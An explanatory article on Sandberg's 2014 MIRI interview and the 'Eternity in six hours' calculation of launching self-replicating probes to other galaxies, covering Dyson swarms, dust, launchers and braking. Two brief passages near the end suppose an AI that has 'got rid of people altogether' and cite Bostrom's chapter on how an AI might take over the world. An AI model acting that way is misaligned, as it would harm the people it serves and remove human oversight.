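# Anders Sandberg's 2014 MIRI interview on intergalactic space colonization

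## What was the interview about, and what calculation did it start from?

*Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization* is an interview about how hard it would be for a civilization with advanced artificial intelligence to settle other stars and galaxies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that researches how to make very capable AI systems safe, published it on 2 March 2014. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, interviewed Sandberg, who studied future technologies and global catastrophic risks at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Sandberg had a doctorate in computational neuroscience.

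Most of the interview concerns one paper, *Eternity in six hours*, by Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg, who were colleagues at FHI. It was published in *Acta Astronautica* in 2013. In it, they calculated what the inhabitants of one solar system would need to send self-copying machines to every galaxy still within reach. They meant it as a contribution to the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the expectation that alien civilizations are common and the absence of any sign of them. If humans could do this with few resources, an older civilization could have done it long ago, which makes that absence harder to explain.

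Muehlhauser sets that framing aside in his first question. He asks how hard the project would be for an "AGI-empowered, Earth-based civilization". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. The change in framing affects how to read the numbers. A delay of ten thousand years makes little difference to the Fermi paradox, since aliens may have had a head start of billions of years. But for someone wondering what follows the arrival of AGI, it matters a great deal whether the delay is thirty years or ten thousand.

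### MIRI's interviews

In MIRI's review of its 2013 research, Muehlhauser gave five aims for work of this kind, including interviews: to test MIRI's assumptions against people who might disagree, to learn things relevant to its strategy, to make it easier for other researchers to take up open questions, to build relationships with those researchers, and to explain small pieces of MIRI's outlook to the public. He judged interviews "a highly efficient way" to serve some of these aims. Each took a few hours of staff time, compared with 10 to 60 hours for an in-depth blog post. He said this was his impression, and he had no measurements to support it.

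MIRI published 16 interviews in the second half of 2013, and Muehlhauser planned at least four a month for the following year. MIRI published 54 in 2014, but midway through the year it gave the series lower priority because of "apparent diminishing returns", and most of the later interviews were ones the staff had already begun. The Sandberg interview dates from the busy early months. It did little for the first of the five aims, since FHI and MIRI were collaborators and Sandberg was not an outside critic. But Muehlhauser does press him on the weak points of his paper, and much of the interview's value comes from those exchanges.

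### Exploratory engineering and two assumptions

Because nobody can test an intergalactic probe, Armstrong and Sandberg rely on exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics would allow a future civilization to build, without claiming to know when or how anyone will build it. They follow Eric Drexler, an engineer who used the approach for nanotechnology. They admit that it is fairly easy to show that a machine is compatible with physics, but much harder to estimate when, how or whether anyone could make it.

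A design in this style doesn't have to be good. Sandberg tells Muehlhauser that he and Armstrong considered a "steampunk" power station, in which iron mirrors focus sunlight on boilers that drive turbines. No sensible civilization would choose it, but they wanted to check that large-scale solar power would still be possible if the local rock lacked the elements for big photovoltaic panels.

The method has had some successes. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first got to space. It also cites Arthur C. Clarke, who described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI acknowledges that it picked these examples to make its point and that a full list of failures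 might look much worse. It calls Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation "a striking example" of the genre. Their calculation relies on a long chain of machines that all have to work, whereas Tsiolkovsky needed only one equation and the energy content of some known fuels, but they argue that most links in the chain have substitutes.

To separate the plausible from the merely possible, Armstrong and Sandberg make two assumptions. The first is that, in the long term, people can do under their own control anything that happens in nature. Cells copy themselves and brains think, so they treat self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence as achievable "over the next few millennia, one way or another". They would also accept reprogrammed cells or modified animal brains in place of robots. The second assumption is that people can automate any task they can perform, including building factories.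 The size of a project is then no obstacle in itself, because a small set of machines can build more machines for as long as energy and material last.

The argument depends more on the second assumption. Nature has many examples of self-copying but none of an industry that runs unattended across a whole planet. The assumption requires AI, which Armstrong and Sandberg expect at some point in the coming millennia. Muehlhauser instead assumes AGI from the outset and asks what remains to be done.

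### The replicator

The payload is a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet, builds what it needs from local material and then copies itself. Armstrong and Sandberg place its mass between those of two published designs. The heavier one is a self-reproducing spacecraft that the engineer Robert Freitas described in 1980, whose replicating part would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to copy itself. They treat 500 tonnes as a reasonable upper bound because Freitas assumed so little new technology. The lighter one is a theoretical molecular assembler that would weigh far less than a bacterium, but nobody knows how to make it.

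For the main case they choose a 30-gram replicator, using living things as a guide. The smallest acorn weighs about a gram and uses sunlight to build a large structure that produces more acorns. A replicator on an asteroid would face harder conditions, with rock instead of soil, and they allow the other 29 grams for manipulator arms and the AI. Memory is not the constraint, because three grams at the density of DNA, about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, would hold more than all the data that people had stored by the time of the paper.

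The 30-gram figure is a judgement, and the upper case is about 17 million times heavier. That ratio appears again at the end of the calculation.

### Mercury and the Dyson swarm

Launching billions of probes takes far more power than any planet receives, so the plan calls for a Dyson swarm, a large set of separate solar collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Armstrong and Sandberg propose getting the material by taking apart Mercury, which lies close to the Sun and consists largely of metal, much of it iron.

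They start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels power mining machines and launchers that throw rock into space, where factories turn it into collectors, and the collectors beam energy back to the mines. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

- a third of the sunlight that falls on the collectors ends up as usable energy;
- a tenth of that energy goes into lifting material off the planet, at about nine megajoules per kilogram, and the rest goes into breaking up rock or is lost;
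- turning rock into a working collector in its proper orbit takes five years;
- half of Mercury's material is suitable.

Growth on these terms is fast because each new collector speeds up the mining. Sunlight at Mercury's distance carries about 9,200 watts per square metre, so by a rough calculation the first square kilometre of panels could lift some 34 kilograms of material off the planet every second. At that rate, five years would supply enough material for nearly 700 square kilometres of new collectors. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years. The individual assumptions matter less than one might expect, because under exponential growth a less efficient process still finishes after a few more rounds.

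Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as Mercury's orbit, comes to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg call this "ample" and think a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a framework of struts is more likely.

### How far the probes can go

Once the swarm is in place, launching can begin. Each probe consists of a replicator and the rocket and fuel that will stop it at its destination. It carries no fuel for speeding up, because a launcher that stays behind, such as a coilgun or a laser, accelerates it. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half the energy fed to the launcher becomes the probe's kinetic energy.

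The number of galaxies a probe can reach depends on its speed, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. Many galaxies visible today are already too far away for any probe to reach. The reachable universe consists of the galaxies that a probe launched now could still reach. Armstrong and Sandberg solved the equations of motion for an expanding universe numerically, then multiplied the reachable volume by the average density of bright galaxies. At 50% of the speed of light, a probe can travel 1,240 megaparsecs (a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light-years), and 116 million galaxies lie within that distance. At 80%, the limit is 2,330 megaparsecs and 762 million galaxies. At 99%, it is 4,090 megaparsecs and 4.13 billion galaxies.

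These distances depend on the assumption that dark energy, the cause of the accelerating expansion, makes up 73% of the energy in the universe and keeps a constant density. The probes will get further if it weakens over time and less far if it strengthens. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a 10% longer reach would add about a third to both the number of galaxies and the energy required.

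In Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, probes travel from one origin directly to every target, an approach they call high fan-out. Earlier writers mostly imagined colonization as a slow wave, with short hops from star to star and a pause at each stop to gather resources. Reaching a distant galaxy takes nearly the same energy as reaching a near one, apart from the spare probes that guard against collisions with dust, but it takes longer. Stopping on the way would waste time while the expansion of the universe carries more galaxies out of reach. On arrival, a replicator builds its own Dyson swarm and launches probes at all the stars in its new galaxy more or less at once, so two or three generations of replicators are enough to reach nearly every star.

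### Where the six hours come from

The title refers to probes that brake with nuclear fusion rockets. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator and travels at 80% of the speed of light. It weighs 15 tonnes at launch, nearly all of which is the braking rocket and its fuel. Its kinetic energy at that speed is two thirds of its mass times the speed of light squared, or 8.99 × 10²⁰ joules. Two probes go to each of the 762 million galaxies in case one hits something, so the total is 1.52 billion probes and 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules.

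The collectors deliver a third of the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and the launchers transfer half of that to the probes, or 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts. Dividing the energy needed by this power gives about 21,600 seconds, or six hours.

Armstrong and Sandberg did the same sum for three other designs, and fusion turned out to be the slowest of the four.

| Braking rocket | Launch mass with 30 g replicator | Speed (share of light speed) | Number of probes | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
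|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 t | 50% | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 15 t | 80% | 1.52 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 165 billion | 2 hours 19 minutes | 4,390 years |
| None | 1 kg | 99% | 165 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The last column shows how much the results depend on the replicator weighing only 30 grams. A replicator 17 million times heavier needs a braking rocket heavier by the same factor, and the time required rises from six hours to 11,400 years. A single fusion probe would then weigh about 250 million tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg call the longer times "insignificant on a cosmic scale", which is fair for aliens with billions of years to spare but less reassuring for Muehlhauser's question.

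The six-hour figure is an amount of energy, expressed as the time a complete swarm would need to collect it. It excludes the three decades of construction and the voyages, which last billions of years for the farthest targets. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilization spread over a few stars could power the launches with a small fraction of its energy, without diverting a solar system's entire supply for six hours. Sandberg tells Muehlhauser that it would be "practically irrelevant" if the job took 15 years.

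A launch lasting 11,400 years would need a swarm that lasts as long, which is not certain. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), in an account of work by the astronomer Brian Lacki, explains that collectors have to orbit the star at many different inclinations to catch light going in all directions. On such orbits, their paths cross. Project Dyson's *How Long Does a Dyson Swarm Last?* (2026) gives Lacki's result that, without active control, collisions would grind a swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun to dust in 41,000 years. A swarm closer in would orbit faster and presumably be destroyed sooner. A swarm that is steered and repaired could last longer, and the swarm's lifetime is hardly a problem for the 30-gram replicator.

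### Would the machinery on Mercury melt?

Heat is a more serious difficulty. Late in the disassembly, a good part of the Sun's output goes to machines on one small planet, and most of it becomes heat. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, by the blogger thequantummilkman, calculates that the surface would have to be about 97,000 kelvin to radiate away the Sun's full power. Temperature varies only with the fourth root of power, so cutting the power to a ten-thousandth still leaves 9,700 kelvin. Tantalum hafnium carbide, which has about the highest melting point of any material, melts near 4,000 kelvin. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the problem of cooling Mercury's core but do not include a temperature limit in their model.

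The heat therefore limits the rate of mining. If every joule spent lifting rock leaves another joule behind as heat, as thequantummilkman assumes, removing the planet at the maximum rate would take about 50 years with a surface at 4,000 kelvin. It would take about 850 years at 2,000 kelvin, roughly the temperature at which Mercury's rock and iron melt. The growth curve would reach this limit after about two decades, and thequantummilkman concludes that the whole job would take decades to millennia longer than the 31 years.

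The physics of this seems right, and it is a sound criticism of the 31-year figure. It is a weaker objection to the swarm itself, which does not need half of Mercury. Enough iron film to cover the whole sphere, at a thousandth of a millimetre thick, would weigh about 3.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, a thousandth of the planet's mass. Lifting that much with the surface at 2,000 kelvin would take less than two years. If struts, engines and waste rock weighed ten times as much as the film, the lifting would still take only about 16 years. thequantummilkman also suggests lighter collectors, but leaves open whether sheets so thin would keep their shape.

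Asteroids are another option, since many small bodies shed heat more easily than one large one, and the asteroid belt holds about seven times the mass of the film. The essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, which rebuilds Armstrong and Sandberg's model and tests asteroids and other variations, also rates the disassembly of Mercury as unlikely.

The heat problem doesn't affect the six hours, which start only once a swarm exists, but it puts the schedule before that point in doubt. Epoch AI summarizes the paper as arguing that humanity could begin colonizing the reachable universe "within decades". Those decades are mostly the 31 years on Mercury, and that timeline now depends on thin film or asteroids.

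## Could the probes survive the journey and stop at the far end?

Each probe has to cross as much as four billion parsecs of thin gas and dust at a large fraction of the speed of light, and then stop. In his first question, Muehlhauser quotes Armstrong and Sandberg's warning that their assumptions about intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency are "the most vulnerable part of the whole design", since small changes in them cause huge increases in the energy and material required. They add that ten times as much large dust would make it difficult to get beyond the Local Group, the small group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and Andromeda.

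### Dust between the galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive an impact of 800 kilojoules, roughly a grenade blast, and repair any lesser damage. At 99% of the speed of light, a grain that weighs 1.5 billionths of a gram and is about a hundredth of a millimetre across carries that much energy.

They leave out shielding and rely on redundancy, the number of probes sent to one target so that at least one can be expected to arrive:

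R = exp(dAρ)

Here d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. The exponent is the average number of dangerous grains in the narrow tube of space that the probe sweeps through. For A they take one square centimetre, and for ρ 2.79 × 10⁻²⁸ grains per cubic centimetre, or one grain in a cube 15,000 kilometres on a side. At the 4,090-megaparsec limit for probes at 99% of light speed, they get R = 30.7 and round it up to 40. (The printed inputs give about 34. One sentence also puts the distance at 4.09 megaparsecs, where their table has 4.09 billion parsecs, but the calculation uses the larger figure.)

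If each probe has a 1 in 30.7 chance of arriving, all 40 will fail about a quarter of the time, so the paper's claim that 40 probes "guarantee" an arrival is wrong. Probes sent to nearer galaxies have much better odds.

In the interview, Sandberg says that a single probe has a reach of 1,194 megaparsecs, which is 4,090 divided by the natural logarithm of 30.7. Over that distance, a probe meets one dangerous dust grain on average, so its chance of surviving is 1/e, or 37%. Its chance of surviving a trip across the local supercluster, which Sandberg puts at 33 megaparsecs, is 97%. He concludes that the supercluster would be within reach even if the dust were 36 times denser.

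The warning about the Local Group is too pessimistic by the paper's own formula. Ten times as much dust would cut the single-probe distance to 119 megaparsecs, which is still several times the width of the supercluster. The most distant galaxies would be out of reach, because each would need about 700 trillion probes at 99% of light speed. But 40 probes per target would still be enough to reach galaxies out to 440 megaparsecs, about five million of them. The fusion probes behind the six-hour figure would do better because they travel at 80% of light speed, where a grain has to be nine times heavier to do the same damage. On the paper's assumptions about grain sizes, ten times as much dust would raise their redundancy from two to about 24 and the launch time from six hours to three days.

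The dust density may also be too high, because it comes from a study that set only an upper limit on intergalactic dust, based on the absence of an X-ray halo around a distant quasar. Armstrong and Sandberg extend this density to grains as large as a centimetre, although most models have few grains above a thousandth of a millimetre. Their formula also ignores that dust thins out as space expands. But large grains block little light for their mass, so astronomers can hardly see them. When Muehlhauser asks which analyses are needed next, Sandberg marks his priorities with stars, and only the distribution of large particles gets three stars.

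The cross-section of one square centimetre is harder to defend for the heavier designs. Armstrong and Sandberg say the probe only has to be that thin while it coasts and can unfold before braking. A five-kilogram antimatter probe with the density of rock would be a rod about 20 metres long, which is at least imaginable, but a 15-tonne fusion probe with the density of water would be 150 kilometres long. Sandberg points out that a long enough "javelin" starts to take hits from the side.

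A later report, *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018), estimates the most impact energy a probe could absorb as the energy that holds its material together, about 66 megajoules per kilogram for diamond. At 80% of light speed, a 15-tonne diamond probe could therefore survive a grain of at most 16 milligrams, over a million times heavier than the one that would destroy the 2013 probe at the same speed. Such grains would be about 100,000 times rarer, so a stubby probe with a cross-section of one square metre could be safer than the 150-kilometre needle. Real probes would fall short of this limit because an impact concentrates its damage in a cone.

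### Dust inside the Milky Way

Muehlhauser first asked about travel within our own galaxy, where the problem is worse. Sandberg says densities within galaxies can be a few million times higher than outside, which reduces the single-probe distance to about a thousand parsecs, or 3,300 light-years. It could be shorter if large grains make up more of the dust. Sending more probes soon becomes impractical because the number required grows exponentially with distance. A flight of 20,000 parsecs through the disk would take nearly 500 million probes for one expected arrival.

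Armstrong and Sandberg concede that launching probes from the Sun directly to the whole universe may not be feasible, and they propose staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the galaxy. In the interview, Sandberg suggests flying above the plane of the galaxy, since most of the dust lies in a thin disk with a scale height (the height over which the density falls to 37%) of about 400 light-years. If his figure of a thousand parsecs is right, probes launched straight up from the Sun would pass through the equivalent of only 400 light-years of dense dust, and nearly nine in ten would get out. Probes aimed within a few degrees of the plane would need a detour or a staging point.

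Flying more slowly also helps, though mainly below 10% of light speed. A probe needs energy equal to only 0.5% of its rest mass to reach 10% of light speed, compared with 15% to reach half the speed of light. (At 99%, the kinetic energy is 6.1 times the rest mass; Sandberg says seven.) Crossing the galaxy at 10% of light speed would take around a million years, which he thinks might be "totally acceptable" for a civilization with no rivals.

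Slower probes can't reach as many distant galaxies, but according to the 2018 report, they could recover some of the lost range by stopping along the way. Armstrong calculated for Sandberg that a probe travelling at half the speed of light would reach 1,240 megaparsecs after a single launch, but 2,310 if it stopped every billion years to gather resources and accelerate again. That would bring more than six times as many galaxies within range.

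### Shielding

Armstrong and Sandberg mention a disposable shield that flies ahead of the probe and ionizes incoming particles, so that a magnetic field on the probe can deflect them. Sandberg tells Muehlhauser that their informal, unpublished analysis suggested that shielding good enough for interstellar travel was possible if engineers could build with atomic precision.

More detailed work came with Breakthrough Starshot, a project announced in 2016 to send gram-scale craft to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, at 20% of the speed of light. Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues (2016), in *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium*, calculated the damage from interstellar gas and dust. Each dust grain would vaporize a small crater, and together the craters would strip about half a millimetre from the front of the craft, or up to three times as much if the path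 holds more dust. They recommend a needle-shaped craft shielded by one to three millimetres of graphite. Gas would do much less damage, and a hundredth of a millimetre of graphite would protect against it.

The risk from large grains is again uncertain. Hoang and colleagues find that one grain larger than 15 thousandths of a millimetre would destroy a gram-scale craft. With the standard model of grain sizes, the chance of meeting one is about 10⁻⁵⁰. But radar surveys have detected interstellar grains of 10 to 30 thousandths of a millimetre, and measured fluxes give a chance of about 8 × 10⁻⁸ of meeting a grain larger than 10 thousandths. Both risks are negligible for a trip of four light-years, but they differ by more than 40 powers of ten, which matters a great deal for a trip across a galaxy.

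They also examined ways to push dust aside. Electric repulsion would not work, because even a strongly charged craft would turn a grain back only when it was about an atom's width away. Light works better, especially if one craft flies ahead to clear a path for a second.

At speeds above the 20% of light speed considered so far, the hydrogen between the stars hits a probe as a beam of energetic protons. Sandberg calculates in the 2018 report that at 87% of light speed this beam would deliver 46 kilowatts per square metre to the front of the probe, more than 30 times the intensity of sunlight at Earth. Heating alone would not stop a thin probe. A metre-long cylinder with a cross-section of one square centimetre would reach the melting point of iron only at speeds far above 99% of light speed. The protons also break chemical bonds and set off showers of secondary particles inside the probe,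 and he doesn't calculate how much of this damage it could survive. In his comparison, dust is usually the tighter limit for small probes, while the need to brake is the main limit for heavy ones.

### Which launcher?

Muehlhauser asks Sandberg which kinds of launcher he trusts most.

Sandberg considers railguns "likely entirely out" for reaching speeds near light speed. A railgun pushes a sliding conductor along two rails that carry a current, and friction and plasma wear the rails away. Existing railguns reach a few kilometres per second.

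The 2013 paper mostly assumes coilguns, in which a series of electromagnetic coils pulls the projectile along without touching it. The coils have to switch very fast, and the projectile can become magnetically saturated, which limits the push from each coil. Sandberg proposes using more coils to compensate for saturation. A quenchgun is a variant in which superconducting coils store energy as current and release it suddenly as the projectile passes. He describes both designs as modest extrapolations of current engineering. Their theoretical efficiency is close to 100% according to the literature, but the paper assumes 50%.

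However, the barrel would have to be about 150 million kilometres long, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, for a probe accelerating at 40,000 times Earth's gravity to reach 80% of light speed. Starshot's sail would have to withstand the same acceleration. Sandberg calls such launchers "feasible but cumbersome".

Particle beams and lasers do not need a barrel. A particle beam is in effect a stream of tiny projectiles, and the probe has to absorb their momentum. It can let them hit it, which heats and damages it, or catch them with a small accelerator of its own. Sandberg had not studied whether this could be efficient.

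Sandberg is more hopeful about lasers. A laser pushes a reflective probe with light, and the main limit is heat from the light the mirror doesn't reflect. The beam also spreads with distance, and its light reaches the receding probe at longer wavelengths. To keep the beam focused, Sandberg proposes a long line of very thin, free-floating lenses. He and his colleagues developed the idea more fully after finishing the paper, which doesn't use it, and he says it still needed to be written up and simulated. If it works, he thinks lasers might be the best way to launch relativistic probes. He gives research on them two stars.

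Lasers accelerate probes more efficiently when the final speed is higher. Conservation of energy and momentum implies that a perfect mirror accelerated from rest to 20% of light speed converts less than a fifth of the energy of the light that strikes it into kinetic energy. For a final speed of 80% of light speed, the share is two thirds, so a laser system that put three quarters of its energy onto the mirror would match the paper's 50%. There may be further losses. *The Hidden Physics Complicating Interstellar Lightsails* (Tomaswick, 2026) describes work by Chao Shen and Jiaze Li of the Harbin Institute of Technology, who found that light exerts a drag on sails moving at a significant fraction of light speed.

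Starshot was the main attempt to develop such a system, and it has stalled. The billionaire Yuri Milner pledged $100 million in 2016, but most of the money never arrived, according to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*. The project's director told the magazine that he had put it "on hold". Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, objects that the project paused in 2024 but has not been cancelled, and that it met the goals of its first phase, which he estimates cost about $25 million. He led Starshot's sail team, so he is not neutral, but he agrees that the solutions exist only as concepts and need experiments.

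Starshot's design calls for 100 million small lasers that together deliver 100 gigawatts for ten minutes. *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (Benford, 2026) puts the array about five orders of magnitude beyond present capability and the necessary drop in laser prices at 100- to 1,000-fold. *Cornell Lightsail Experiment Paves the Way for Interstellar Missions* (Williams, 2026) reports two small experiments by Cornell students, and *Scientific breakthrough could slash interstellar travel to 20 years* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a new ultrathin material, but nobody has built a craft that could make the trip. Even if Starshot were finished, each launch would deliver only about a fifteen-millionth of the energy of one fusion probe, and the sails would not stop at their target.

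### Braking with a rocket

The relativistic rocket equation, which Sandberg calls his "least favourite physics equation", determines how heavy the braking rocket has to be:

Δv = c tanh[(w/c) ln(m₀/m₁)]

where Δv is the change in speed, c the speed of light, w the exhaust velocity (the speed at which the rocket expels its reaction mass), m₀ the mass before braking and m₁ the mass that remains. To stop from 80% of light speed, the ratio m₀/m₁ works out at 3 raised to the power c/w. A rocket that expelled pure light would need a ratio of only 3. At half the speed of light, the exhaust would require a ratio of 9.

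Fusion does far worse because deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, turn only 0.375% of their mass into energy when they fuse. Allowing 5% for the weight of the engine, Armstrong and Sandberg get an exhaust velocity of 8.43% of light speed and a mass ratio of about 450,000. At that ratio, a 30-gram replicator needs about 14 tonnes of rocket, which they round up to 15.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume a perfectly efficient fusion reactor, reasoning that further fusion of the helium could make up for losses. Sandberg tells Muehlhauser that with the 500-tonne replicator, a reactor 45% less efficient would stretch the launch from 11,400 years to a billion years. Whether that is right depends on how he defines "efficient", because exhaust velocity varies roughly with the square root of the energy released.

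| Fusion rocket | Exhaust velocity (share of light speed) | Mass ratio | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the 2013 paper | 8.4% | 450,000 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 45% less energy from the fuel | 6.3% | 43 million | 23 days | 1.1 million years |
| 45% lower exhaust velocity | 4.6% | 20 billion | 29 years | 490 million years |

Sandberg's figure is about right if the loss is in exhaust velocity, but nearly a thousand times too high if the reactor wastes 45% of its energy, which is the more natural reading of his words. In the worst case, matter would be short as well as energy, because the 1.52 billion probes would together weigh about two and a half times as much as the Earth, nearly all of it fuel. The problem is much smaller for the 30-gram replicator. Sandberg advises critics to look for fundamental limits on efficiency or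 on the size of the payload.

The estimate could also be too high. Sandberg's 2018 report uses a fusion exhaust velocity of 11.9% of light speed, which matches the 0.7% of mass released when ordinary hydrogen fuses into helium. With that velocity, the mass ratio falls to about 10,000, and the 15-tonne probe shrinks to roughly 300 kilograms.

Cosmic expansion also helps by slowing a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it. The paper's rocket sizes don't account for this. By a rough calculation, a probe launched at 80% of light speed would slow to 55% after about ten billion years, when distances between galaxies have doubled, and could then stop with a rocket of about 50 kilograms. Around two thirds of the fusion probes' targets would take longer than that to reach.

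### Sails, ramjets and fuel that lasts

A probe could save nearly all of this mass by braking against the target galaxy's gas with a magnetic sail, a loop of superconducting wire whose field deflects charged particles. Each deflection takes a little momentum from the probe. Sandberg cites a calculation by Dana Andrews and Robert Zubrin implying that such a sail could slow a probe from 99% of light speed to ordinary interplanetary speeds in about two centuries. The gas between galaxies is too thin for this, so braking would start close to the destination and take at most a few hundred light-years. That is well below the roughly 3,300 light-years Sandberg expects a probe to survive inside a galaxy, although the open loop would be a bigger target for dust than a needle-shaped probe.

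The Bussard ramjet, an older idea, would collect interstellar gas with a vast magnetic funnel and burn it in a fusion reactor, so the ship would not have to carry its own reaction mass. If the funnel brings the gas to rest relative to the ship, the resulting drag takes momentum from the ship, which can regain it only by expelling the gas faster than it came in. Fusion cannot do this when the ship is moving faster than about 12% of the speed of light. A ship that needs to stop can use the same drag to slow down, with no need for a reactor to overcome it.

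Armstrong and Sandberg left both devices out to keep their estimate conservative. Williams (2026), in *Interstellar Travel IV*, counts magnetic sails among the most plausible ways to reach another star within a human lifetime, but stopping from near light speed in another galaxy is much harder. Sandberg also describes a laser brake, in which one section of the probe flies ahead and shines an intense beam back to slow the payload. He doubts such ideas would change the totals by many orders of magnitude, though he thinks magnetic sails might "vastly improve efficiency". He gives two stars to research on braking with sails or lasers, and says it depends on a power source that will still work after an intergalactic trip.

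"Eternity in Six Hours" says little about how well the fuel would keep. Tritium has a half-life of about 12 years, so the fusion probes would have none left on arrival. But it decays into helium-3, which also fuses with deuterium and releases slightly more energy, though the reaction is harder to start. The fission probes have a worse problem, because uranium-235 has a half-life of 704 million years and less than 1% of it would remain after a flight of five billion years.

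## What would AI have to do, and would the first to expand keep its lead?

A replicator that stops in another galaxy can't rely on help from home, because a message could take billions of years to get there. Its AI would have to find ore, build and repair factories, choose targets and launch the next probes. Sandberg says little about this in the interview. He tells Muehlhauser that full AGI is "presumably by assumption able to run the infrastructure we require", but he thinks less might be enough, since many animals build elaborate structures and navigate complex surroundings without much general intelligence.

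Neither Muehlhauser nor Sandberg discusses whether the AI would share human values. The engineering doesn't depend on this, so the same probes would work whether the AI served humanity, served a single government, or had got rid of people altogether.

### Why colonization mattered to MIRI

For people worried about AI, colonization mattered largely because it showed how much was at stake. In late 2014, an online group read the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* using a reading guide from MIRI. *Superintelligence 8*, the group's post on the chapter about how an AI might take over the world, gives Bostrom's estimate that colonization could make available at least 10⁸⁵ computational operations, enough to run 10⁵⁸ human lives as software. That allows 10²⁷ operations per life, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ per second for a hundred years.

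The details of probe design hardly matter to the argument about stakes because these numbers are so large. If probes reached only one galaxy in a billion, the same arithmetic would still give 10⁴⁹ lives.

Bostrom also thinks human intelligence would be enough to take over much of the accessible universe, provided that whoever had it was patient, careful about existential risks, and a "singleton", meaning internally coordinated and without opponents. Because the last condition excludes opponents, his claim doesn't address competition.

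The post lists the usable share of these resources as an open research question and refers readers to the follow-up studies Sandberg suggests in the interview. The next week's reading was about what an AI would want.

### Replacing a billion people

In 2014 Nick Beckstead, a research fellow at FHI, asked the science fiction writer Charles Stross whether space colonization was feasible. Others had recommended Stross as one of the best-informed pessimists. Stross thought that an industrial civilization probably needs at least a billion people, counting education, entertainment and care as well as manufacturing. He found it very hard to see how a colony could replace Earth's civilization with fewer than hundreds of thousands of people, and moving that many would mean accelerating a vessel the size of a nation.

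But Stross saw "no insurmountable obstacle" to interstellar colonization if advanced AI or mind uploading (running a human mind on a computer) existed. He thought a wave of colonization at close to light speed could follow. His remaining doubt was whether either technology is possible in principle.

This is a significant concession from a sceptic, and Muehlhauser's assumption of AGI removes the remaining doubt. AI could supply the labour and knowledge of a billion people, but those people also use a vast stock of specialized machines. A 30-gram replicator would still have to build those machines, or simpler substitutes, out of rock.

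Sandberg's research list includes better designs for self-replicating installations with "materials closure", meaning they can get every material they need from their surroundings. He calls NASA's classic study of a self-replicating lunar factory "ancient by now". He also wants to know how much AI such an installation needs. He gives both items one star, his lowest priority, which seems low given how much of the plan depends on them.

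He still held the view about animals in 2023, when he told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, that robots able to take asteroids apart and build Dyson swarms need not match human intelligence. The comparison with animals is limited, because termites build their ventilated mounds from soil, and they grow from eggs, so no termite has to know how to make another. A machine with an animal's abilities could perhaps follow a blueprint that AGI had designed at home, but it would struggle if the local rock lacked something the blueprint required.

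In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, is more optimistic about the hardware. He expects humanity to have self-replicating machines before it has interstellar propulsion, which he thinks could be practical within half a century. He called self-replicating probes "imminent" in the title of a 2022 paper. Like Sandberg with his steam-driven power station, he looks for old technology that can be built from simple materials, and he argues that a probe could build a Magnox nuclear reactor, a British design from the 1950s, from materials on the Moon. He relies heavily on his own earlier studies to show feasibility, and a feasible design is still a long way from a machine that has copied itself.

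Ellery also thinks the probes need capable AI, with limits on what else it can do. He thinks large language models are poorly suited to the job because they don't learn by sensing and acting in the physical world, and he prefers systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. His judgement is about one kind of AI, and success at computer work doesn't refute it, because that work doesn't include smelting ore or noticing a worn bearing.

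### Finding the target

Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that the probes' destinations would be known. Sandberg made the same assumption in his 2018 report, with only minor course corrections along the way. Galaxies commonly move at a few hundred kilometres per second relative to the general expansion. At 300 kilometres per second, a galaxy would drift about five million light-years during a five-billion-year flight, or about fifty times the width of the Milky Way's disk. The sender would have to predict that motion, or the probe would have to observe its target and steer.

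Sandberg suggests that large structures in orbit could serve as very powerful telescopes, and he gives one star to research on automated astronomy and planning. The steering computer also has to survive the trip. In the 80,000 Hours interview he calls this an unusual engineering problem, because on Earth it is normally cheaper to replace a machine than to make it extremely reliable. A probe between galaxies would have to repair or recycle itself.

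### Errors in copying

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that von Neumann probes, which are self-copying spacecraft, would deteriorate over generations even if each one worked when it was new. Kowald studies ageing at Newcastle University and takes the idea from cell biology. Ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins, are themselves partly made of protein, so a faulty ribosome can produce faultier ribosomes. Below a critical accuracy, errors grow with each generation until production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above that accuracy, where living cells normally operate, the error rate settles at a stable level.

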